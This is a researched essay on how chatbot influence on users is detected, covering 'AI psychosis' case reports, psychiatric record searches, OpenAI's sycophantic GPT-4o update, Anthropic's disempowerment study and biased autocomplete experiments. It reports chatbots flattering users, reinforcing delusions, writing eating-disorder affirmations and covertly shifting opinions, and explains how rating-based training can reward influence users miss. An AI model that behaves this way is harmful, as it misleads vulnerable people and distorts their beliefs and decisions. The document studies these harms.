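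In such research, it is hard to find out who is right. Vazire explains the method in the essay *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010). For example, participants gave a speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, and coders measured their anxiety by looking for nervous movements on the video. Participants rated their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did, while friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity. Neither had an advantage for talkativeness and assertiveness, which anyone can observe.

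If the same holds for chatbot use, users should know more than their friends about a private struggle to stop. Friends might be better at judging whether a user's supposed great discovery is nonsense, because the answer reflects on the user's intelligence. Withdrawal from other people is easy to see, but in Vazire's results visibility alone did not make friends more accurate. This is another reason to suspect that the extra question produced much of the 54-point gap in reports of isolation. However, Vazire studied lasting traits, and people may judge a belief that formed over three weeks quite differently.

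Psychiatrists have long asked relatives for a collateral history, an account of the patient from someone who knows them, partly because patients may lack insight. In *Insight into schizophrenia* (2004), family members scored higher than patients on every component of insight, including recognising the illness and seeing psychotic experiences as abnormal. A diagnosis can also depend on who is interviewed. *Borderline features are associated with inaccurate trait self-estimations* cites a study by Zimmerman and colleagues in which 9.1% of interviews with patients led to a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, compared with 27.3% of interviews with informants. This threefold difference is about as large as the gap in insight in the Human Line reports.

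But informants do not always report more. Nielsen, Kølbæk and colleagues (2023), in *Are informants required to obtain valid ratings*, made the matched comparison that the chatbot survey lacks, with 49 Danish outpatients who had schizophrenia. Trained raters scored each patient's symptoms from 1 to 7, first from a filmed interview with the patient, then from a questionnaire completed by a relative, friend or care worker, and finally from both.

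The average score for delusions was 3.3 from the interviews but 2.3 from the informants' questionnaires. For passive social withdrawal, both sources gave an average of 2.5. Informants gave significantly higher scores only for excitement. When the raters used both sources, the scores rose to 3.6 for delusions and 2.9 for withdrawal, partly because the scale requires raters to give the highest score the evidence supports. But the increase also means that informants knew of some symptoms that the interviews had not revealed.

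Patients reported their delusions well because they can describe a belief to an interviewer without recognising it as a delusion. Someone who is still convinced of the belief won't mention it on a harm-reporting form, but may describe it to a clinician who asks open questions.

The comparison has limits. Of the 49 patients, 45 were taking antipsychotic medication, and people in an untreated first episode may reveal less than these patients did. Nielsen and colleagues also found that many informants struggled with the questionnaire, so the informants may have known more than they wrote down.

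Researchers in other fields sometimes ask different questions of the person being studied and of someone who knows them. *Acute alcohol-related dysfunction as a predictor of employment status*, a study of drinking among men in Izhevsk, Russia, used reports from another member of the household for drinking bouts and drunken behaviour, but the men's own reports for how much they drank. Researchers studying chatbot use might similarly ask relatives about sleep and missed work, and users about failed attempts to stop.

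### How relatives get it wrong

Relatives have their own biases, which differ in direction. In Vazire's research, friends and family rated people more favorably than people rated themselves, but they were still better at telling the most intelligent or creative participants from the least. Parents were so generous that Vazire's team mostly stopped asking them, and Vazire told EarthSky that their ratings were "useless". Such a parent might be slow to accept that a child is ill.

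Living with someone's difficult behaviour can lead relatives to overstate it. *Comparing self and informant perspectives on neuropsychiatric symptoms in older adults* (2025) found that informants reported more problems with impulse control than patients with mild cognitive impairment did. The researchers suggest that patients may play down their irritability or aggression, while informants who bear the burden of it may overestimate its severity. A husband or wife whose marriage has collapsed might similarly overestimate how serious a partner's chatbot use was.

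Users can be biased too, sometimes in the chatbot's favour. One participant whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied realised that the chatbot might have lied, but excused it on the grounds that it might not have known it was lying. The participant wrote that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". This person had noticed the problem but was too attached to the chatbot to condemn it.

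### Whether the illness came first

Relatives may blame a chatbot for an illness that had already begun. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (2026) points out that people with emerging psychosis or loneliness may seek out AI companionship, so heavy use could be an early sign of illness. People in a first psychotic episode often search online about their delusional perceptions, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026), and they can now ask a chatbot instead. A family that later reads the chat history would see the delusion developing there, whether or not the chatbot had made it worse.

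Families also tend to look for an outside event to explain the illness. Lajmi, Omri and colleagues (2021), in *Beliefs about schizophrenia's causes among family members*, questioned 32 relatives of patients in Tunisia, and 81% named emotional shock as a cause. In a Mexican study, *Symptoms and Etiological Attribution*, patients as well as relatives blamed mainly social factors for the psychosis. So when a recovered user and their mother agree that the chatbot was responsible, they may both be wrong.

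The Human Line reports can't settle this. Among users, 54.7% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 8.9% of onlookers, but only the users' form had a question about medical history. Clinicians judged that 58.9% of the onlookers' reports described a suspected first episode of mental illness. That figure doesn't resolve the problem, because it depends on relatives volunteering any earlier illness, and the clinicians' agreement on it was poor (kappa 0.35).

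An existing illness does not rule out harm from the chatbot. The woman whose sister spoke to Futurism had schizophrenia long before ChatGPT reportedly led her to stop her medication. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (2026) describes a review of documented cases that distinguishes chatbots that may set off new symptoms from those that may amplify early ones or help develop a harmful story. A mother who wrongly believes a chatbot started her son's illness could still be right that it made the illness worse. In an earlier paper quoted in Mint's *The dangers of sycophantic AI*, Morrin and colleagues wrote that it is unclear whether chatbots can cause psychosis in people with no existing vulnerability.

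The chat logs that Moore and colleagues analysed leave little doubt that chatbots encouraged delusional ideas, but the logs can't show how the users would have fared without a chatbot.

The order of events also affects how we judge the user's account. If a man was already becoming psychotic and the chatbot made no difference, he is right that it did not change him, and his sister is wrong to blame it. She may still be right that he has become suspicious and stopped sleeping. Medical notes from before anyone suspected the chatbot could help show when those changes began.

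## What psychiatric records show and miss

Doctors and nurses write notes while treating a patient, often before anyone knows how the illness will turn out, so medical records are a useful check on what users and relatives say later. One research group in Denmark and another in Tennessee have searched the records of large psychiatric services for mentions of AI.

### A search of ten million notes

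Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, whose 2023 editorial had predicted chatbot delusions, published the Danish study in 2026. They started with everyone who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025, a total of 53,974 patients with 10,712,856 notes.

They searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten likely misspellings of each, which they got from ChatGPT. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read these notes separately, looking for signs that a chatbot might have contributed to the patient's symptoms, for example by reinforcing a delusion or answering questions about suicide methods. They discussed disagreements until they agreed.

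The researchers found potentially harmful use in 38 patients. The main problem was delusions in 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and an eating disorder in five. Every other category, including mania and depression, had fewer than five patients. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from describing individual cases, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence was in each. The notes also described 32 patients whose use seemed constructive, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness, and 20 who used chatbots for practical tasks.

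The 38 cases among 53,974 patients (0.07%) don't show the rate of harm, because nobody asked the patients systematically about chatbots. A case could be counted only if the subject came up and a member of staff wrote it down. Surveys cited in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* suggest that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health. Those surveys covered the general public in Germany and the UK and chatbot users in the United States, so the figure for Danish patients may be quite different. But if even one in 20 of the Danish patients had used a chatbot this way, there would be about 2,700 of them, more than 20 times the number whose notes mentioned a chatbot.

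The search terms were also narrow. If a nurse had written that a patient talked to Grok all night, the search would have missed it unless the note also contained the word "chatbot" or "ChatGPT".

The number of notes mentioning chatbots rose over time. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says that part of the increase in harmful cases probably comes from greater awareness among the staff who write the notes, and calls the cases found so far "the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that many cases are missing, but the study can't show how many. Some of the 38 cases may also be false alarms, since the researchers counted anyone whose notes were compatible with harm.

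### First episodes at Vanderbilt

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched their records after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues released the results in June 2026 as a preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, and published them in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October.

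*Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (Лищук, 2026) describes a study in which researchers searched psychiatric records from December 2022 to April 2026 for words such as "AI" and "ChatGPT", and kept only patients diagnosed with psychosis. This reduced more than 578,000 encounters to 187, involving 73 patients. Three raters read the notes and divided the patients into three groups. In 28 patients, chatbot use appeared to have made the symptoms worse, which the researchers called AI psychosis. Another 17 had used chatbots in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no evidence that they had used a chatbot.

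Psychiatric News reports that the 28 patients with AI psychosis made up 0.013% of the 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt in that period, or about one in 7,700. The share among patients with psychosis must be higher, because the total includes people treated for any mental health problem. As in Denmark, the count depends on what staff wrote down.

These small numbers may help explain why psychiatrists' experiences have differed so much. John Torous, who treats psychosis in Boston, expected a wave of patients after reading about AI psychosis in the news, but he told the Harvard Gazette in *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026) that it never came. Vanderbilt found fewer than one case a month across its whole medical centre, so a psychiatrist there could easily have seen none. Yet Sakata had counted 12 such patients in San Francisco by August 2025. More people in San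 Francisco may use chatbots heavily, or Sakata may have asked about them more often than other doctors.

Seventeen of the 28 patients with AI psychosis (60.7%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 neutral users and eight of the 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it.

The raters also judged what part the chatbot played, using four roles that Torous and two others had proposed in *The Lancet*. In 18 cases they rated the chatbot an amplifier, meaning that it reinforced distorted ideas the patient already had. In six they rated it the object of the delusion. They rated it a catalyst in only three cases, meaning that it set off new symptoms, and a co-author in one, meaning that it helped the patient build up a harmful story over many exchanges.

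A chatbot could amplify existing symptoms even in someone having a first episode, because symptoms often begin well before a doctor sees them. Someone in this early stage can get answers from a chatbot at any hour, and Sheffield told Psychiatric News that such people are confused by what is happening to them and "hungry for answers".

The high share of first episodes in this group may also have other explanations. Patients who have been ill for years have more notes, so their notes are more likely to mention a harmless use of ChatGPT, which would put more of them in the neutral group. Staff may also question new patients more thoroughly. The patients with AI psychosis were younger than the others, and young people may be more likely both to use chatbots heavily and to be in a first episode. The group with no recorded chatbot use probably includes some users whom nobody asked about it.

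Bergson and colleagues note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and they link this to the model's sycophancy. However, about 23 of the 40 months they studied fell after the release, so about 16 cases would have come after it if cases were spread evenly over time. Growing chatbot use and greater awareness among staff could account for the other eight.

### Reading one patient's chat logs

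Even when a note mentions a chatbot, it may not record what the chatbot and the patient wrote to each other. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, points out that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they told it. Pierre and colleagues could read the chat logs of the woman who believed she could reach her dead brother, so they could see what she and the chatbot had written.

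She was a 26-year-old medical professional with a history of depression, anxiety and ADHD, but not of psychosis or mania. She said she had worked with language models, though not chatbots, and understood how they functioned. After 36 hours on call without sleep, she started using GPT-4o, first for everyday tasks and then to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

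She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" information about her brother, and told it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online and told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it told her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something". Several hours later, she was agitated and believed that ChatGPT was testing her, and doctors admitted her to a psychiatric hospital. Her delusions cleared with treatment, and she went home after seven days.

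A short note saying that the patient had been using ChatGPT and believed she could talk to her brother would have left out the chatbot's warnings, its later encouragement, and her own part in steering the conversation. Pierre and colleagues concluded from the logs that the chatbot had clearly helped the delusion to form. Pierre went further in comments to Live Science, saying that the idea had arisen only during that night of heavy use, according to Antena 3's *O tânără, cadru medical, a ajuns la psihiatrie*. The logs are good evidence of what she wrote that night, but they can't rule out earlier thoughts that she never typed.

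Her second episode makes the chatbot's role harder to judge. Her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her antidepressant and the stimulant she took for ADHD. She had gone back to ChatGPT, now running on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. Pierre and colleagues write that these delusions arose largely without encouragement from the chatbot, which suggests its part in the first episode may have been more coincidental than causal. Both times, she was short of sleep and taking the stimulant.

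After the second admission, she described a long-standing tendency towards magical thinking and planned to use ChatGPT only for work. It is unclear from the published case whether she made this plan because she thought the chatbot had made her ill or because she thought she was prone to illness whatever she used.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a different case, in which clinicians judged that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the main cause. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes plans by Pierre and others to study chat logs from more patients alongside their medical histories. This could show whether symptoms tend to appear before or after heavy chatbot use.

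### Who reaches a clinic, and when

People with psychosis often reach care because someone else has noticed a change. *Service user and carer experiences of seeking help for a first episode* (Tanskanen, Morant and colleagues, 2011), a British study, found that relatives often recognised the illness before the patient did, but that often no one sought help until there was a crisis. The pattern may extend beyond psychosis. *Pathways to mental health services for young people*, a review covering mental health problems in general, cites two studies in which 70% of participants had sought care on their family's advice. In one of them, only 16% had decided to seek it on their own.

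Poor insight explains some of this, but probably not all. Gorsic, Caratan and colleagues (2025) report in *Insight into psychosis in patients in the early stages of psychotic disorders* that around 30% to 50% of people in early psychosis have impaired insight, so at least half may have some awareness that they are ill.

Families also miss signs of illness. Patients and relatives interviewed for *Exploring attachment, trauma, and cannabis use in psychotic disorders* described misreading the earliest ones. *We need to talk*, a study of young men at high risk of psychosis, adds that people who withdraw from others can develop symptoms without anyone noticing. If someone uses a chatbot alone in their bedroom, their family may see few signs of a problem.

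Treatment can therefore come late. Among the 269 patients in *The Influence of Mental Health Literacy, Migration, and Education*, the median time from the start of psychosis to treatment was 30 weeks. Naqvi, Hussain and colleagues (2009), in *Pathways to Care*, found an average delay of 14.8 months among 93 patients with schizophrenia in Karachi, although a few very long delays probably raised the average. On average, 1.56 attempts to find help came before the one that succeeded. In *First Episode Psychosis in Patients Aged 18 to 30 Admitted Involuntarily*, the median delay was only two weeks, perhaps because conspicuous or dangerous behaviour brings people to hospital quickly. Nkire, Kinsella and colleagues (2024), in *What is the duration of untreated psychosis worldwide?*, note that delays vary widely between and within continents and that longer delays are associated with worse outcomes.

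Such delays limit what the record studies could find. If the 30-week median held in Denmark, half the people whose psychosis began in mid-November 2024 would still have been untreated when the Danish search ended in June 2025. The cases that reached the records soonest would tend to be the most dramatic, like the woman doctors admitted within hours. Doctors detained Jim, the sign-maker who used Grok, only after he damaged a neighbour's property.

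Clinical records are especially likely to miss influence that falls short of illness. A man who believes for a year that ChatGPT is a spirit, but keeps his job and worries nobody, may never see a psychiatrist. The woman who fell out with her brother would have no reason to see one either, since she has no symptoms to treat.

The records also contain little information about who made the connection to the chatbot. When ChatGPT appears in a note, the patient may have brought it up, a mother may have blamed it, or a doctor may have asked about it. Olsen and colleagues did not report which of these had happened in their 38 cases, so the cases can't show how many patients recognised the chatbot's influence themselves.

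### Why the records do not settle the cause

To know whether a chatbot harmed a patient, researchers would need to know how that patient would have fared without it. Olsen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine this from their notes. Vanderbilt's ratings don't show it either, even though words like "amplifier" and "catalyst" sound like findings about cause. The raters inferred these roles from what clinicians had written, using a scale that nobody had clinically validated.

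Sheffield suggests that people in early psychosis are looking for answers, which would also explain why they turn to a chatbot, whether or not it then makes them worse. Torous points out that people in the reported cases often stayed up all night and cut themselves off from others, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. If the chatbot kept them awake, it contributed even if its replies were harmless. But sleeplessness can also be an early symptom of psychosis.

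All 73 patients at Vanderbilt had psychosis and had reached care, so comparing them with one another does not solve the problem. Researchers would also need to know how many similar people used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well, and most of those people would never appear in psychiatric records.

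## How users rated harmful conversations with ChatGPT and Claude

Users can rate their conversations with ChatGPT and Claude using thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI and Anthropic collect the ratings. These ratings would be a convenient way to detect harm if people disliked the conversations that harmed them. In April 2025, OpenAI relied on such ratings when it decided to release a GPT-4o update, which it withdrew days later.

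### The flattering update

The update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally gave good results. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing them with everyone else. It looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies they preferred and how they used the product. These users seemed to like the update. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

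Experienced employees also talk to each new version before release, and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style, although colleagues had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while. OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' unease was enough reason to hold back an update that users liked. It released the update, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

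The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Users complained in public within days. After ChatGPT told one user that they had "just said something deep as hell without flinching", the user wrote "Oh God, please stop this", according to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noted on 30 April that several journalists planning stories about the problem had already contacted him. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up. The company says it was watching both user feedback and internal signals that weekend, so it is unclear how much the complaints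 sped up the decision.

The update could please the users who tested it and then annoy the public because an average rating can rise even when many people are unhappy. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in 10,000 of them had complained, there would have been 50,000 complaints, and the average rating could still have gone up. People may also enjoy praise at first but find it irritating after many repetitions. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and overlooked how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

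### Who complained

OpenAI's posts don't show whether the people who complained were the ones being influenced. A user who objects to flattery has noticed it but may not have been influenced by it. For example, the user who begged ChatGPT to stop evidently didn't believe the compliment.

In one of the more alarming examples, reported in the news item *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. Someone who really had an eating disorder might have been grateful for them.

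Complaints from later that year give a better idea of how people catch a chatbot flattering them. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT, covering July to December 2025, and read a selection closely. Some users had noticed the same stock praise at the start of every answer. Others had tested ChatGPT, including a start-up founder who proposed bad business ideas and got support for all of them. Some asked another chatbot the same question, or caught ChatGPT reversing its position when they reworded a question.

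Most of these methods require the user to already have some doubt, or to know enough about the subject to recognise undeserved praise. Noshin and colleagues also found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought out affirming replies, which gives them less reason to run such tests. But some affected users did notice the effect and blame the chatbot. One user with anxiety wrote that ChatGPT gave them illness statistics whenever they asked, which left them stuck in a spiral of worry. The posts can't show how many other users were affected without noticing.

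The public outcry led OpenAI to withdraw an update whose flattery was easy to see, but the delusion cases suggest that the version it restored could still mislead people. The strange emails to Sam Altman arrived in March 2025, before the update, and Allan Brooks began his three weeks of mathematics with ChatGPT in May, after the withdrawal.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy before each release and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also said it would be willing to block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests looked good, and would sometimes let volunteers try new versions early. In its first post, the company had also said it would change how it used feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction counted heavily.

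### Three kinds of distortion

In January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Who's in Charge?*, a much larger study of what users approve of. They examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, and more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", their term for the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

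The woman who quarrelled with her brother could experience all three kinds of distortion. If the chatbot confirmed her false suspicion that he was taking their mother's money, that would be reality distortion. If she let it decide whether he was a bad person and adopted a verdict that didn't fit her values, that would be value judgement distortion. If it wrote a message breaking off contact and she sent it even though it didn't reflect what she wanted, that would be action distortion.

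Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortions, because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or what they did afterwards. They called a distortion "actualized" only when the user's own words suggested it had happened, such as when a user stated a new false belief or wrote that they regretted following the chatbot's advice.

Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with no obvious relevance, such as coding help, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the potential for each kind of harm in these conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, a conversation might be graded mild if the chatbot failed to correct a mistaken statistic, and severe if it told a user that they were right about a government plot. To protect privacy, the researchers studied model-written summaries instead of the conversations.

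| | Severe potential | Actual distortion | Ratings where potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where distortion was actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above average | Below average |

The first two columns describe the week in December, and the last two describe the rated conversations. Severe cases were rare, but Sharma and colleagues point out that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

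Claude seldom invented falsehoods in the conversations with potential for reality distortion. More commonly, it agreed too readily with something the user already believed, most often about what another person thought or felt. In the value judgement cases, it called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users usually asked for these verdicts and rarely argued with them, so Anthropic says in its summary of the research that they were not being passively manipulated. The woman in the example might remember asking for the chatbot's opinion of her brother and conclude that it had not pushed her into anything.

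### Why the ratings were high

Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. For each of the three kinds of distortion, the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. If users had noticed this potential and disliked it, their ratings should have been lower.

The high ratings don't show that users liked being misled. Someone who asks for a message to an ex-partner and gets one ready to send has good reason to be pleased, and the message may do no harm. Potential for harm is only a risk, so users probably got good advice in many of these conversations. We also don't know how the same users would have rated a more balanced reply, because they never saw one. Differences between subjects may explain part of the pattern, since people who ask about relationships might rate more generously than programmers whose code doesn't work. These differences can't explain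 all of it, because Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within every subject area.

Timing may explain some of the difference. The share of ratings that were positive rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose over that period, especially after May 2025, so these conversations came disproportionately from months when ratings were generally higher. If two-thirds of them came from May 2025 or later, we would expect about 81% of their ratings to be positive, one percentage point above the average, even if the potential had no effect on how users rated them. The published comparison combines all the months, so it does not rule this out.

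The raters were also not typical users. They chose to press a rating button, which people are more likely to do when a conversation seems very good or very bad. Pressing it also sends Anthropic the full conversation, so users who were embarrassed by what they had written may not have rated it, and some of them may have had regrets.

There is also some doubt about which conversations belonged in the flagged group. When Sharma and colleagues compared Opus's grades for 50 conversations with one person's, Opus gave the same grade 74% of the time and was within one grade 96% of the time. The second figure offers limited reassurance because there are only four grades, and a difference of one can decide whether a conversation counts as moderate or mild.

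Even if users were only slightly more positive about these conversations, ratings would be a poor way to find them. Suppose users rate 100,000 conversations, 1,000 of which distort someone's beliefs. If 85% of those 1,000 and 80% of the others get a thumbs-up, the company will receive 19,950 thumbs-down ratings, 150 of them for conversations that distorted a belief. A reviewer who read only conversations with a thumbs-down would find about one such case in every 133, compared with one in every 100 for a reviewer who picked rated conversations at random.

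### Belief and regret

Ratings differed more sharply once a distortion had apparently happened. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. They told Claude that it had opened their eyes, and some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. Users in the action cases gave below-average ratings. They had typically sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had written or coached them through. Their comments to Claude included "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

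The study's definitions produce much of this contrast, so it is weak evidence that people recognise bad advice once they have acted on it. A conversation counted as an actual action distortion only if the user had done something because of Claude and also regretted it, resented it or realised that it went against their own judgement. The rule for value judgements similarly required regret, discomfort or disavowal. A user who sent a message written by Claude, damaged a friendship and felt fine about it would not have counted. For reality distortion, the user only had to express firm belief in something false, and the instructions include "thanks for opening my eyes" as an example. The method therefore selected dissatisfied users for the first two categories and many enthusiastic ones for the third.

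The low ratings for value judgements may also be based on very few conversations. Sharma and colleagues found no actual cases of this kind in the 1.5 million conversations from December, and while developing the test, they found no clear example among the rated conversations.

The result for false beliefs is more informative, because under the rules the researchers would also have counted users who regretted having believed something. Few seem to have regretted it. But the researchers could see regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Someone who realised a month later that there had been no conspiracy would probably not return to the old chat to say so. Brooks returned to ChatGPT with Gemini's answer, but others may just close the window. The study can therefore show that these people still believed at the time, but not whether they recovered later.

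Even so, visible consequences probably help people recognise an influence. If a man sends his former girlfriend a message that Claude wrote and she blocks him, he knows within minutes that something has gone wrong. He can reread the message on his phone and see that it doesn't sound like him. He also knows that Claude wrote it, so Claude is a conspicuous and plausible cause, the kind that Nisbett and Wilson argue people can usually name.

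But consequences don't always have this effect. Users with false beliefs also lost money, damaged relationships and got into legal trouble, and most of them went on believing. A woman who thinks her family is conspiring against her may take their anger as confirmation. Micky Small still believed in her soulmate after one failed meeting and stopped only after a second. A bad outcome is most likely to change someone's mind if it contradicts what they expected and they can't easily explain it away.

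### What happens when ratings become training

Companies can also use ratings to train chatbots, so a misleading rating can reinforce a problem as well as hide it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. OpenAI's April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the company changed several things at once, including how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations, it could not say how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

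Training a chatbot on user ratings can unintentionally reward influence that users don't notice. Suppose a chatbot can agree with people who are angry at a relative in either a gushing or a calm way. Out of 100 users, 30 see through the gushing version and press thumbs-down, but only ten do so with the calm one. If both versions move users' opinions by the same amount, training on the ratings will favour the calm one. This would discourage the kinds of influence that users detect, while users would continue to approve of the kinds they miss.

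Training on ratings can also encourage flattery that users never asked for. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the training of chatbots already in public use, found that people tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when chatbots often say "thank you" or "have a good night". A model trained to predict thumbs-up ratings can therefore learn to score pleasantries highly, even if users were rating the help they had just received. Users also tended not to reward clarifying questions early in a conversation, so the rating model scored long answers higher than questions. The developers did not train directly on these predictions, and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

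*Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, argues that chatbots trained on people's preference for comforting responses learn to confuse supporting a person with endorsing what the person believes. A frightened user may need sympathy, but a chatbot that shows sympathy by agreeing will also tell the user that there is something to fear.

Developers often train a separate preference model to predict which replies people will prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of these models would favour disempowering replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations with Claude's help, choosing ones likely to provoke such replies, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each of them 32 times. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, then picked the best reply from sets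 of increasing size. If it favoured disempowering replies, it would pick them more often as the sets grew, because larger sets would contain more of them, whereas if it scored them low, it would pick them less often.

The proportion barely changed. This is better than the users' ratings would suggest, and it is consistent with Anthropic having trained the model on more than people's approval. But a preference model that neither rewards nor penalizes disempowering replies can't be relied on to remove them through training. Developers also use other kinds of training, such as examples based on written principles, so this experiment does not show how a finished chatbot will behave.

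The two kinds of reply could differ very little. In one conversation, a tired and hungry user with a report due at five o'clock asks the chatbot to decide what they should do. Both published replies tell the user to eat and then go back to work. The first gives brisk orders, while the second adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds doable. The preference model scored the first much higher (0.838 against -0.139), and the study classed it as disempowering. Many people would call it good advice for someone who hadn't eaten by one in the afternoon. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their automated grader sometimes classed replies differently only because of phrases like those in the second reply, and sometimes for no apparent reason.

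OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could solve part of the problem. If the company asked people a month later how satisfied they were, the man whose girlfriend blocked him would have had time to regret the message, and training could take his regret into account. The plan would help less with false beliefs, because people who still hold them may be just as satisfied. The woman who cut off her brother might be grateful to the chatbot a year later, whether or not he had ever exploited her.

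## Biased writing assistants whose users did not notice the bias

Case reports and psychiatric records can't show what people would have believed without a chatbot, but an experiment can estimate this. If researchers randomly assign people to write with a biased AI assistant or alone, the two groups should hold the same opinions on average beforehand. If their opinions then differ by more than chance would produce, the assistant is the likely cause. The researchers also know the direction of the bias because they chose it, and they can ask the assistant's users whether they noticed it.

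In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, built on OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue the text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made its suggestions favour social media for half of these people and criticise it for the other half. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved opinion the other way. Both effects were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

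### Standardised tests, fracking and the death penalty

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues published a larger follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Its two experiments had 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. In the survey that followed, the researchers hid the question about testing among unrelated topics to stop people guessing what the researchers wanted.

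In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and the suggestions came from GPT-4. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant suggested continuing that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. This time the researchers had recorded everyone's opinion weeks before the writing task.

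Participants gave their opinions from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 for "not sure". Those who had used the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those who had not. In the second experiment, people who wrote alone showed no such shift from their earlier answers.

The suggestions also moved opinions more than the list of arguments did, so the arguments themselves can't explain the whole effect. People saw the list once, before they started, and could skim it. The suggestions arrived in the middle of a thought, fitted what the person had just typed and came back at the next pause. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

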